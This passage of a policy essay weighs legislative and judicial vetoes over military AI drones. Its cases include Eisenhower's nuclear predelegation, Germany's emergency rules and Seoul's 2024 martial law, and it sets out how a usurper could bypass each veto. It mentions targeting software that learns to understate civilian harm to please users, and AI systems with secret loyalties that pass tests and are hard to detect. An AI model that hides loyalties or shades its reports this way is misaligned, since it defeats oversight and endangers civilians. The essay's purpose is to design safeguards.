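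Software can narrow the choice even earlier. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. By the time a person sees the list, the system has left out most of the alternatives. It may also have learned to understate the harm because that pleases its users. A usurper could exploit the court's reliance on such a list without deceiving the software, by having an aide label members of parliament as armed insurgents before the file reaches the court.

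The three institutions should therefore get the underlying evidence, and at least one should have a source that the armed forces don't control. Asking reviewers for their own view before they see the system's advice isn't enough, because Holbrook's volunteers gave theirs first and then changed it. It would be safer to make the reviewers' first decision final unless they can point to new evidence.

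The institutions could also test their reviewers with fake files, as airport security agencies do when they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans. If one file in 50 were fake, the 2,000 targets in Iran would have included 40 tests. A reviewer who approved most of them would need a rest or more training. A separate office would have to remove the fakes after the review so that they never reach a weapon.

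### Which strikes can wait?

A veto on each strike is practical only when strikes are rare, the target will still be there after a proper review, and a mistake would be grave enough to justify the delay. Nuclear first use usually meets all three conditions. The approvers should come from outside the president's administration, and retaliation after a confirmed nuclear attack should not require a vote.

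Several institutions can also approve some planned attacks on fixed targets. NATO's threshold of 20 expected civilian casualties is a reasonable model, because it left the most dangerous cases to political leaders and let commanders decide the rest. But the person who wants the strike shouldn't be the only one to estimate the casualties, because a commander who expects 25 could avoid needing political approval by reporting 19.

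The deliberate killing of a named person far from any battlefield is another good candidate for approval by several institutions. In July 2010 Justice Department lawyers wrote an opinion approving an attack on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. His father sued, and in December a federal judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought it raised a question for the political branches. A drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. A court would have had more than a year to examine the evidence, though it could hardly have reviewed the moment of the strike.

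Most other military uses fail at least one condition. Missile defense is too fast, and attacks on ships or vehicles that may soon move are often too frequent and too urgent. An advance permit works better for these uses.

The 400 drones in the capital are the hardest case, because firing on a crowd is grave and ought to be rare, but the decision can't wait five minutes. If the crowd is about to kill someone, three distant institutions will answer too late. If it isn't, they may see only a picture and a label that the president's staff have chosen. The decision to shoot is better left to people on the spot, as at Kavanaugh's courthouse.

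## Which vetoes still work in an emergency?

If an enemy fleet appears off the coast at 3 a.m., the navy may have ten minutes to arm its drones, too little time to reach a court and two legislative chambers. Laws that require outside approval therefore usually contain an exception for emergencies. Some give a commander authority in advance, some let the government act first and seek approval afterward, and some let the official who wants to act waive the requirement. These exceptions weaken the veto to different degrees, depending mainly on who decides that there is an emergency and what happens if the approver never answers.

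### Eisenhower's advance authority

From the mid-1950s President Eisenhower allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him. He began with air defense over American territory, signed a broader authorization in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among these commanders.

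Eisenhower delegated this authority because a surprise attack might kill the president or cut the lines to Washington. If nobody else could order a response, the Soviet Union might hope to win by striking one city. He limited the authority to major attacks, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or an assault on a large American force abroad. It lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. According to the National Security Archive, a commander also had to "make every effort" to consult the president first, as far as the survival of his command allowed.

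The commander decided whether these conditions applied, and he could treat silence from Washington as approval. The partly declassified instructions in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* went further, allowing the Atlantic commander to assume that the United States had been attacked once he had established that communications were impossible. But radios also fail in peacetime. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation, later reported that Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. He also reported that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had delegated his authority to subordinates, although Eisenhower had wanted nobody to do so without his specific approval.

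A similar rule for the coastal drones would let a depot commander arm them when headquarters stopped answering, and a usurper could cause that silence by jamming communications. A safer rule would require something several institutions can observe, such as hostile ships on two separately run radars.

Limits on targets would help too. By 1964 commanders had to try to consult the president before using nuclear weapons, except against threats in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. The National Security Archive reports that Eisenhower had considered such use "a very much less serious matter" because few civilians would be nearby. If the drones' advance authority covered only warships far from land, a commander who misjudged the situation could still start a war but couldn't take the capital.

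Hardly anyone could check how commanders understood these rules. According to Burr, Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. During the 1964 election campaign President Lyndon Johnson denied that such authority existed, though he had renewed it that March. In 1998 unnamed sources told reporters that parts of it were still in force (Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). A president can delegate his own authority in secret, but institutions that share a veto should set the terms of any exception themselves.

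### Acting first and asking afterward

In February 2011, as Libya fell into civil war, two German military planes carrying armed soldiers flew 132 people from a Libyan oil field to Crete. The foreign minister had telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before, but the Bundestag never voted. The Parliamentary Participation Act (Bundestag, 2005) lets the government act without prior consent when danger is imminent, or to rescue people whose lives a public debate would put at risk. The government must then request consent without delay and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses.

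The Greens sued over the missing vote and lost four years later. Even so, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015) gave parliament most of what it needs. The government first decides whether danger is imminent, but the court can fully review that decision, using the facts the government had at the time. The judges reasoned that if they deferred to the government, the exception could become the rule. The American Insurrection Act, by contrast, largely leaves the final decision to the president.

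The Greens lost because the planes had returned before the Bundestag could have voted. In such cases the government owes parliament only a prompt and detailed report. This makes sense for a rescue, since parliament can't recall planes that have already landed. But machines tend to shorten operations, and if drones can finish an attack in two hours, more missions will be over before parliament can meet.

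Neither the act nor the ruling sets a deadline in days for the vote. A mission that the Bundestag hasn't rejected can therefore continue for a while, even if the government is late in asking for consent. For minor missions, silence expressly counts as consent after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of members ask for a debate. A mission counts as minor only if it involves few soldiers, is clearly of little importance and isn't part of a war. Drones would make the first condition much easier to meet.

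American surveillance law, by contrast, treats a judge's silence as a refusal. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the attorney general may start emergency electronic surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before a judge approves it, but must notify a judge at once and submit a full application within seven days. If the judge refuses or doesn't answer in that time, the surveillance must stop and the government generally can't use in court what it collected, which gives officials a reason not to invent emergencies.

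That penalty, excluding a recording from court, would not work for weapons because a court can't reverse a shooting. The automatic deadline is more useful because it protects people even if the judge is ill, undecided or locked out of the building, as long as the agency obeys it. On a drone, the lock chip could enforce the deadline with its own clock.

Such deadlines also tend to get longer. The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 allowed 24 hours, and Congress extended the limit to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. The extensions had a practical purpose, since lawyers need time to prepare a proper application, but they made the exception seven times as long.

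### The Pentagon's urgent purchases

To meet an urgent need, the Defense Department can skip much of the usual paperwork when buying equipment it expects to field within two years. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints the Defense Department's procedure with Air Force additions. A program may cost up to $525 million for development or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars.

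The Joint Staff confirms that a need shared by several services is urgent, and each service confirms its own urgent needs. A "milestone decision authority", usually an official in the buying service, then approves development, production and fielding. This official can grant exceptions, including to the two-year limit, and decide which known defects can remain in the equipment troops receive, even some that affect safety. The department may delegate the decision to whatever level delivers equipment fastest. In the Air Force, the decision on smaller programs can pass to an executive who manages a group of programs, and from there to any authorized individual.

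The procedure has some internal checks. For programs that the testing office oversees, the department's chief weapons tester must agree before production begins. Within a year after the equipment enters service, the department must appoint an official to study whether to scrap it, keep it for the current conflict or make it permanent. If the department keeps it for the conflict, it must renew that decision at least every two years, but it can do so any number of times. The procedure also doesn't require troops to stop using a weapon if the decision is late.

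Like the waivers in Directive 3000.09 and Senator Slotkin's bill, this leaves the emergency decision with the department that wants the weapon. Congress still has to provide the money, though the secretary can use "rapid acquisition authority" to spend some existing funds on an urgent need without the usual transfer procedure.

| Emergency rule | Who decides that there is an emergency | If the approver stays silent |
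|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's advance authority | The commander | The commander may act |
| Germany's imminent-danger clause | The government, with full court review later | The mission may continue for a time, with no fixed deadline |
| US emergency surveillance | The attorney general | Surveillance must end after seven days |
| Pentagon urgent purchasing | The military services or the Joint Staff | No outside approver is involved, so the weapon can stay in service |

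### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea tested a stop vote on the night of December 3, 2024. Shortly before 10:30 p.m., President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, claiming he had to protect the country from North Korea and "anti-state forces". Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law* explains that the cabinet must review such a declaration, but the president doesn't need parliament's consent. He must lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members, 151 of 300, demands it.

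The main opposition party called its members to parliament at 10:40 p.m., according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. A military decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's, took effect at 11 p.m. (Korea Pro's *The swift rise and fall of martial law in South Korea*). The army had therefore banned the only meeting that could quickly end martial law.

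Police surrounded the building and helicopters brought in troops. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) reports that more than 150 members had arrived by around midnight, but many struggled to get into the chamber. The 67-year-old speaker climbed a fence. Outside, an opposition spokesperson grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked him whether he was ashamed, and the soldier backed away.

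At 12:24 a.m. soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building, where aides had piled up furniture to block them. At 1:02 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and the soldiers left over the next hour (The Korea Times (2024)). Yoon accepted the vote only at 4:27 a.m., and his cabinet lifted martial law a few minutes later.

The members acted quickly, and some officers also gave them time. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, of the command that defends the capital, later testified that he had held up the helicopters' request to enter Seoul's restricted airspace because nobody would explain their purpose. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, told reinforcements to wait at a bridge short of parliament. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the door and drag members out, and that he hadn't carried out the order.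 Yoon denied giving it.

On April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none (I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of the verdict, the court held that judges may review a declaration of martial law. It also found that Yoon had given the order Kwak described, and that the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted half-heartedly. Few troops refused openly, but most went where their officers sent them and then did less than they could have.

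### If the troops had been machines

The motion had 39 votes more than it needed, so it would have failed if the troops had kept out 40 of the 190 members. If drones had left a depot 90 minutes away when Yoon began to speak, they would have arrived by about midnight, an hour before the vote. Drones already in the city could have surrounded the building before most members arrived.

Shouting at a drone or grabbing its barrel wouldn't delay it. Furniture in a hallway might have slowed some machines, but members still had to reach the hallway. Colonel Kim's delay is the most interesting case because he didn't belong to the unit that needed his permission. A person in his position could also delay drones, unless the armed forces had automated airspace control or the drones' software let them fly without permission.

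The hours after the vote may matter even more. The soldiers began to leave almost at once, more than three hours before Yoon accepted the result, and they seem to have treated the vote itself as a reason to stop. Drones would have stayed until someone who controlled them recalled them, so Yoon could have kept them around the building while he looked for a way to reverse the vote.

The court's power to remove Yoon didn't depend on what soldiers did that night, but using it took four months and required a state that still obeyed judges. If the drones' weapons had needed the Assembly's approval to unlock, and the lock had worked, Yoon's decree against political activity would have kept them locked by barring the Assembly from voting.

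### How long does each approver have?

| Veto | How fast approvers can decide | Time the threat allows | Suitable exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Days | Months, while factories build the weapons | A fast vote |
| Deployment abroad | Days | Days for most missions, hours for some rescues | Action first, with a fixed deadline for a vote |
| Domestic role | About two and a half hours in Seoul | Minutes to hours | Standing permissions for search and air defense |
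| Activation | Perhaps an hour, if keyholders are on call | Minutes for a surprise attack | A permit signed in advance |
| Engagement | 5 to 15 minutes | Seconds for an incoming missile | Advance authority for certain types of target |

A purchase veto has the least need for an emergency exception, because a legislature can usually approve money faster than a factory can deliver a new weapon. Congress approved $40 billion in emergency money three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An exception is easier to justify for weapons that already exist, but a legislature can approve a reserve fund for these beforehand and list what it covers.

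Approval afterward is useful only if the approver can still undo something. Instructions to the Atlantic commander required him to warn the crews of piloted aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Missiles could not be recalled, as the National Security Archive points out in a history of early nuclear forces. A ship carrying drones to a foreign strait can turn around, so a legislature can reasonably let it sail and vote within, say, three days. Later approval doesn't work for a strike, which can't be undone, or for giving a drone a new role in the capital, because a usurper may have locked up the people who would vote on it.

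A veto over activation falls in between. A navy can disarm drones that haven't fired, but only if it still obeys the approvers or the lock disarms them automatically. An emergency exception for individual strikes would apply so often that it would replace the rule, so it makes more sense to approve strikes on certain targets in advance.

### When refusing is the mistake

In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. Officials left the request unfilled, and the Defense Department did not make such vehicles its top purchasing priority until May 2007. Nobody outside the department had vetoed the request, but inaction had the same effect as a refusal, and some troops probably died who would have survived in better vehicles.

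Approvers have to weigh such losses against the harm from approving a false emergency. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *D* the damage if they wrongly refuse, and *U* the damage if they wrongly approve. Approving is better when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*U*, or equivalently when *p* > *U*/(*U* + *D*).

Suppose a coup would do 100 times as much damage as a riot that the government fails to stop with drones. The approvers should then let armed drones into the capital only if they are more than 99 percent sure that the danger is real. The threshold might be much lower at sea. If leaving the coast undefended during an attack would do ten times as much damage as arming drones by mistake far from land, a 10 percent chance of a real attack is enough. These ratios are invented, and a country that expects an invasion would choose others. But they suggest that an exception should depend on both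 how urgent the emergency looks and what the drones could do if it turned out to be false.

Deadlock can also block a permit that should be granted. Two chambers run by rival parties might each withhold a permit to win a fight over taxes. A three-of-five rule helps because no single institution can block the permit, and a deadline for a public yes or no would make it harder to stall. Frequent deadlock also gives a leader an excuse to seize power. Even in his speech lifting martial law, Yoon accused parliament of paralyzing the state with impeachments and budget cuts. If a veto often blocks things the public wants, a usurper could more easily win support for abolishing it.

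An enemy may also attack the keyholders. The 0.86 percent failure rate for a three-of-five lock assumes that their absences are unrelated. If there is also a 2 percent chance that one strike on the capital removes three of them at once, the rate rises to about 2.8 percent. Keyholders should therefore have deputies in other cities who have their own equipment.

Germany's constitution provides for emergencies in which parliament can't act. According to a Bundestag research note, declaring a state of defense normally requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, a majority of its members and the consent of the Bundesrat, but a joint committee can decide if the Bundestag can't meet in time or lacks a quorum. The committee has 32 Bundestag members, none of whom may be ministers, and 16 Bundesrat members. It can take over parliament's other work only if two-thirds of those voting in the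 committee agree that parliament can't function. If the chancellor could make that decision alone, a usurper could lock out the full parliament and turn to the smaller body.

Germany's constitution also treats the state of defense as already declared if an armed attack on the country has begun and the responsible institutions can't act at once. This prevents an enemy from paralyzing the country by killing its politicians, but somebody still has to judge that the attack is real.

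### A draft emergency clause

For the coastal drones, an emergency clause could have five parts:

1. The coastal commander may arm the drones without a new permit if an armed attack from abroad has begun or is about to begin and the approvers can't answer in time.
2. The commander must send the evidence to all five institutions at once, and a court may fully review whether there was an emergency.
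3. The weapons lock again after 24 hours unless three of the five institutions vote to extend the period.
4. Nobody may use the exception again within 30 days without such a vote.
5. The exception never covers a domestic role or targets on the country's own land.

The institutions could sign an emergency permit in advance and store it in each drone's lock chip. The commander would activate the permit, and the chip would enforce its area limit and 24-hour time limit.

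If an enemy fleet arrives at 3 a.m., the emergency clause lets the commander arm the drones within minutes and gives the institutions a day to meet. It gives no authority to use them against a crowd in the capital, even if the president claims the crowd is violent. The 24-hour limit does little against a coup, since Seoul's crisis was over in six hours. Protection against a coup therefore depends on the ban on domestic use, which works only if the chip can distinguish land from sea when someone interferes with its navigation.

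A usurper might also invent a foreign attack. That would arm the drones at sea for a day, which could start a war but wouldn't put them over the parliament. Without the fourth part, the usurper could declare a new emergency every morning, much as the Trump administration restarted the 60-day clock on the war in Iran. The 30-day gap is also risky, because a real enemy may retreat and return a week later, but by then the institutions would have had time to sign an ordinary permit.

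The clause is weakest in a long war that begins with a strike on the capital. After 24 hours the drones would disarm while the enemy was still attacking, unless deputies in other cities had taken over. A legislature could allow 72 hours at sea, where a false emergency does less harm, and keep crewed ships for the period after that. It could also copy Germany and treat approval as given when no approver can act. But a navy computer would probably have to determine that no approver could act, and whoever controlled the computer could make it report this falsely.

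The ban on land targets would also weaken the defense against an invasion, because drones armed under the exception couldn't fire at enemy soldiers who reached a beach. Large landings usually take long enough to prepare that the approvers could vote beforehand on lifting the ban for named stretches of coast. Russia, for example, spent months massing troops near Ukraine before it invaded in February 2022. In a surprise landing, the drones could attack the ships on their way in, but human soldiers would have to fight whoever got ashore.

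## Which veto could someone seizing power most easily get round?

A president who wants to send 400 of the country's 4,000 coastal drones to the capital could most easily get round a purchase veto, because the legislature paid for the whole fleet years ago and has no further say. A required vote on domestic use is harder to evade, but only if depot staff refuse to break the law. A working lock on the weapons is harder still to evade. A secret drone force would have no official lock, and its builder would not ask the legislature for permission to deploy it, so only control over money and factories could stop it.

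### Four possible usurpers

A head of government has the most ways to get round a veto. In the coastal drone example, this is the president, who commands the armed forces, chooses ministers and generals, and can claim an emergency. Officers are used to obeying the president, so an unlawful order may look ordinary at first. Alberto Fujimori, Peru's elected president, closed Congress with the army's help in April 1992.

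A defense minister runs the department that buys, tests and repairs the drones, and can often waive its rules. But the president can dismiss the minister, so a minister trying to seize power needs the president's help or has to stop the president from acting. In August 1991 Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defense minister, sent tanks into Moscow while his fellow plotters held President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea.

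A commander usually has only some of the country's drones and crews, and has no power over budgets or laws. During Spain's attempted coup in February 1981, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets of Valencia. The other regional commanders didn't follow him, and the coup had collapsed by the next day.

An insider at a supplier may be able to change the software in every drone before the navy receives it, without commanding any troops. There is no publicly known case of anyone trying to seize power this way.

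### Four paths to a coup with military AI

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The simplest is a flawed command structure, in which the weapons openly obey one person. This could happen without a plot, because the head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to want weapons that follow presidential orders. Legislators can catch the flaw by reading the command rules before they pay, and can then refuse to buy. After delivery, they would have to rely on the later vetoes.

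Secret loyalties are harder to catch. Someone could train drones to behave normally in tests but serve a person outside the chain of command, so legislators might approve them without knowing whom they serve. Forethought warns that the tampering could happen long before any military contract, if an AI company's systems build their successors and pass the loyalty on. In April 2025, it considered existing demonstrations of such deception basic and easy to discover. Requiring a vote before domestic use wouldn't stop disloyal drones, because nobody would request the vote. A lock might stop them, if a different company made it and the drone's main software couldn't control it.

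In the third path, hacking, the attacker takes over drones the state already has. Forethought points out that the attacker wouldn't need all of them and could disable some while using the rest. Many might share a weakness if one company's AI had designed them. A separate lock could keep the hacked drones from firing, but it couldn't restore the ones the attacker had disabled.

Rapid, secret build-out is the only path that doesn't require the armed forces to have AI weapons already. Raising a private army today takes many workers and a long time, so people notice. Forethought expects advanced AI to do much of the design and factory work, which would leave fewer people to notice or object. A purchase veto could prevent this only if it covered private factories as well as government contracts. A plant for general-purpose robots might quickly switch to weapons, so Forethought would have governments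 judge a factory by what it could produce.

The head of government is best placed to exploit a flawed command structure, and an insider at the supplier is best placed to plant a secret loyalty in the AI. Hacking could suit any of the four if they had access to much better AI than everyone else. A minister could hide a build-out in the defense budget, while the head of a large AI company might pay for one privately.

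### Ways round the rules

Someone seizing power could most easily get round a veto over purchase or deployment, by using machines that the approvers have already accepted. This takes no preparation and leaves no unusual paperwork. The president can use the 400 drones without a new contract, and a commander can rely on an old permit if it is broad enough.

A usurper could also get round a veto by relabelling the purpose. The president can describe the flight to the capital as an exercise or as protection for public buildings. A new role may take only minutes to arrange, as police showed with the Dallas robot. Forethought raises the possibility of a firm ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home, with exceptions for foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. Those exceptions would give a usurper a reason to call protesters foreign agents, a problem that a limit based on location avoids.

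Someone seizing power could get round a spending veto by buying or building drones elsewhere. Forethought mentions that a head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement procedures to create a personal guard. Officials in the Iran-Contra affair kept their supply line secret for about two years. But anyone who needs a new fleet still has to find money, parts and a factory, which is slower and riskier than using an existing fleet, at least until AI can do most of the work.

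Declaring an emergency is quick, and usually only someone high in the government can do it. But it gives someone seizing power little help if the veto's emergency exception excludes domestic use.

A minister might prefer to work through maintenance, because whoever runs the workshops handles the spare parts, the software updates and the records of what each drone contains. According to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, both chambers' versions of the annual defense bill would give the government broader default rights to use contractors' technical data and software, and wider authority to reverse-engineer parts. The House version is broader, because the Senate's default covers only noncommercial products and services.

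There is a good military reason for this, since troops shouldn't have to wait for a manufacturer before they repair a drone. Government engineers could also look for hidden instructions more easily. But a department that can make its own parts and change its own software needs less cooperation from outsiders, including any who might notice a plot. With enough time and engineers, a government could also defeat a lock without outside help, so the new rights shouldn't cover the lock's designs.

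### Replacing the approvers

A president who can dismiss the officials who hold a veto doesn't have to persuade them. *Lawmakers warn Hegseth against political firings of generals* (Shane, 2025) reports that on February 21, 2025, lawmakers from both parties asked Defense Secretary Hegseth to justify any dismissals of senior officers before making them. That evening President Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, in a social media post, and Congress had no vote on the dismissal.

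Hegseth removed the Navy's top admiral and the Air Force's second-ranking general the same day. He also dismissed the top military lawyers of the Army and Air Force (their judge advocates general). The Navy's top lawyer had already retired, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. By late October 2026 he had removed about two dozen senior officers, according to El Cronista's *The ‘Pentagon purge’ explained*.

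The administration has explained some of these decisions. Hegseth said a president should be able to choose his own adviser, and that he wanted military lawyers who weren't "roadblocks". In March 2026 he ordered a review of the services' legal offices, arguing that they had become bloated and kept lawyers from advising commanders in the field (TAG24, *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*). Trump later complained that there had been too many four-star generals and that many were "woke" (The Straits Times, *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war*).

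Critics see the changes as a test of loyalty. *How Hegseth’s Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* (Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin) argues that they encourage service members to side with one part of society against the rest. *Uniformed Conformity* (Frankel, 2026) compares Hegseth with George Marshall, who removed many officers before and during the Second World War. Frankel thinks Marshall chose replacements for their ability, while Hegseth favors officers who are close to him or willing to conform.

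One announcement gives Frankel some support. After Hegseth forced out the Army's chief of staff in April 2026, a Pentagon spokesman called the acting successor "completely trusted by Secretary Hegseth", as quoted in TRT World's *Here's how Pete Hegseth sent a seismic shock across US military*. The spokesman also praised the successor's decades of experience.

The same post can lose two holders quickly. In October 2026 Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Chiefs' head of strategy and planning. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) reports that Sylvia's predecessor had left under pressure about a year earlier. An official accused Sylvia of leaking to the media, according to CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner over what official says were leaks*. If true, that is an ordinary reason to dismiss an officer. But an official who wants to remove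 an honest approver can make the same accusation, and the approver may be gone before anyone investigates.

El Cronista relays reports that some officers lost their jobs after disagreeing with Hegseth about matters that included the use of troops on American streets. This is the most relevant claim, but the Pentagon hasn't confirmed it. The removals show how quickly an administration can replace the chairman and the service lawyers. However, those posts are advisory and carry no veto over autonomous weapons, and none of the removals shows that anyone was trying to get round one.

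Federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with military lawyers' independent advice, but it doesn't protect the lawyers' jobs. The Bulwark's *It Was a Bad Year for the American Military* argues that such advisers owe their superiors candid judgment, even when it is unwelcome. That duty is hard to rely on if fulfilling it can end their careers.

A defense minister could also leave a review office too short of staff to check anything by reassigning its lawyers without dismissing them. From September 2025, the US administration authorized about 600 military lawyers to serve as immigration judges. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, said in Military Times' *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (2026) that the lawyers "can't say no" because they must follow lawful orders. A Senate committee asked Congress's audit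 agency to investigate the assignments and report by April 2027, while a House committee rejected a proposal to restrict them.

Even someone with a judge's title may be easy to remove. *Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push* (Goodman, 2025) reports that the government fired an Army Reserve lawyer serving as an immigration judge after he granted asylum at a high rate. Immigration judges belong to the executive branch. Ordinary federal judges keep their posts unless the House impeaches them and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict.

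The argument for letting elected leaders dismiss generals is strong. In April 1951 President Truman fired General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy in the Korean War. Officers whom no civilian could remove might themselves stage a coup. A country can keep this power over its commanders and still give the veto to other institutions that can block an order but can't issue one.

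Laws that only delay a dismissal offer little protection. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside departments, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge ruled in September that this was unlawful but didn't reinstate them, partly because Trump could have given the notice and fired them again.

American law also makes it difficult to give an executive power to someone the president can't remove. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the head of Congress's audit agency couldn't order budget cuts, because Congress could remove that official and the cuts were executive work. Under the same reasoning, an American audit office might not be allowed to hold a key to military drones. Giving keys to the two chambers could be unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha*. A law that bans arming the drones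 at home without a new act of Congress is more likely to be constitutional, but approval would take longer.

A determined government can replace even well-protected approvers over several years. Hungary's ruling party added four seats to the 11-member constitutional court in 2011, then lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. The European Union's top court ruled against the lower age in November 2012, after many judges had left. But these changes required public laws and appointments. A president who needs approval from three courts or chambers has to start changing their membership long before a coup.

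### The same order under each veto

Suppose a country has only one of the vetoes, and its president orders the 400 drones to the capital. The table is for a case where the drones are still at the depot, 90 minutes away, and removing their locks would take about two weeks.

| Only veto in force | Whose cooperation the president needs | Whose silence is enough | What outsiders would see | Time to react |
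|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The depot commander and crew | The legislature's, since it has already voted | Drones in flight | Up to 90 minutes |
| Deployment abroad | The depot commander and crew | The legislature's, since the flight isn't foreign | Drones in flight | Up to 90 minutes |
| Domestic role, without a lock | A commander and crew who will break the law | That of prosecutors and government lawyers | An alert, if the legislature tracks the drones | Up to 90 minutes |
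| Activation, with a lock | Three of five keyholders, or specialists to remove the locks | The inspectors', while specialists work | A permit request or broken seals | About two weeks if specialists remove the locks |
| Engagement, with a lock on each shot | The approvers, every time | The legislature's for the flight, but nobody's for a shot | Armed drones around the parliament | 90 minutes before they arrive, longer before they can fire |

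If the institutions can veto only purchases, the president's order may be legal, and nobody outside the depot has to know about it. A veto over foreign deployment would not help either, because the drones never leave the country.

A veto over domestic roles makes the order unlawful, which gives an honest commander a clear reason to refuse. The president can then dismiss the commander and try the deputy. Replacing everyone who refuses takes longer when a launch requires more people, so the veto is weaker if the navy automates the depot. An alert helps only if someone can act on it within 90 minutes. Legislators could use that time to leave the building, call loyal troops or broadcast what is happening.

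With a lock on the weapons, the president needs more than a willing depot crew to fire them. Without a permit, the drones could still fly to the capital, film the crowd or block a doorway, and people on the ground might assume they could shoot. The institutions should therefore publish whether they have issued a permit for the capital, so that legislators who see drones overhead can tell whether the weapons are supposed to be locked.

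With a veto over each use of force, the president could still surround the parliament with armed drones, which may be enough to keep members away. Jamming the approvers' connection wouldn't help the president fire, because a lost connection counts as a refusal. Deceiving the approvers or threatening their families would help more, and they might refuse one request but give in after several hours. With an activation lock, the drones would not have arrived ready to fire.

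These results depend on who is seizing power. A commander may find the domestic veto harder to get round than a president would, because a crew has less reason to believe that a commander has permission to enter the capital. An insider at the supplier could get round that veto without persuading anyone at the depot. A minister is especially well placed to defeat a lock, because the minister's workshops already handle the drones.

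Forethought argues that takeovers usually require secrecy, because too many people would resist if they knew. It adds that a better-informed public wouldn't help much against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology. That is a good reason to prefer locks that would take two weeks to remove over an alert that comes only once the drones are flying.

### Do more layers help?

A second veto helps if the usurper has to do something different to get past it. Someone who bribes the depot crew would still need a permit, and an insider who hides instructions in the flight software would still have to get past a lock made by another company. Forethought recommends using several suppliers for a similar reason, but warns that this may not help if they all use AI from the same developer. The lock and the flight software could then contain the same hidden loyalty.

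Layers add much less if one person controls all of them. The earlier calculation for the three-of-five lock gave a 0.86 percent chance that a usurper would capture enough keyholders. It treated each capture as a separate event. Now add a 5 percent chance that one person controls all five, perhaps because they secretly depend on the same party leader:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 percent.

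The risk is almost seven times higher, and requiring more signatures barely reduces it. If five of nine keyholders had to sign, capturing them separately would succeed only about 0.09 percent of the time, but the total risk would still be 5.1 percent. Requiring all five of the original keyholders to sign would bring it to about 5.0 percent and block many lawful requests. Keeping the original three-of-five rule but lowering the chance of common control from 5 percent to 1 percent would reduce the total much more, to about 1.8 percent.

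These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure the chance of common control precisely. But they suggest that a seventh signature would add little to the six that the Pentagon's reviews already require from one department.

Two vetoes can overlap in the same way. Suppose the legislature must approve domestic use, and its two chambers also hold two of the five keys. A usurper who captured both chambers would control the vote and two keys, and would need only one more key from the other three institutions. If each of those three has an independent 10 percent risk of capture, the chance of getting that key is about 27 percent. If the chance of capturing both chambers together is also 10 percent, the chance of passing both vetoes this way is 2.7 percent (0.1 × 0.27). If five other institutions held the keys, with independent 10 percent risks, the chance of passing both vetoes would be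 about 0.09 percent, roughly 30 times lower.

The arithmetic leaves out some of the difficulty of separating the vetoes that way. A small country may not have enough independent institutions, and new ones may lack public trust. Extra layers also block more lawful requests. If each of three layers wrongly stopped 5 percent of necessary actions, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop about 14 percent.

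### A veto in the usurper's hands

A refusal may also help someone seizing power. Suppose the defense minister sends a militia to the parliament, and the lawful president wants to use the 400 coastal drones to defend it. An ally of the minister among the approvers could delay the request, demand more evidence or stay away. The three-of-five lock limits this risk because no single institution can block the permit.

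A separate vote in the legislature brings the risk back. If both chambers must approve domestic use, a usurper needs to control only one of them to keep the drones on the coast. If the usurper has a 10 percent chance of capturing each chamber, independently of the other, the chance of controlling at least one is 19 percent. Requiring both chambers to approve may therefore give weaker protection against a rogue minister, even if it looks stronger against a rogue president.

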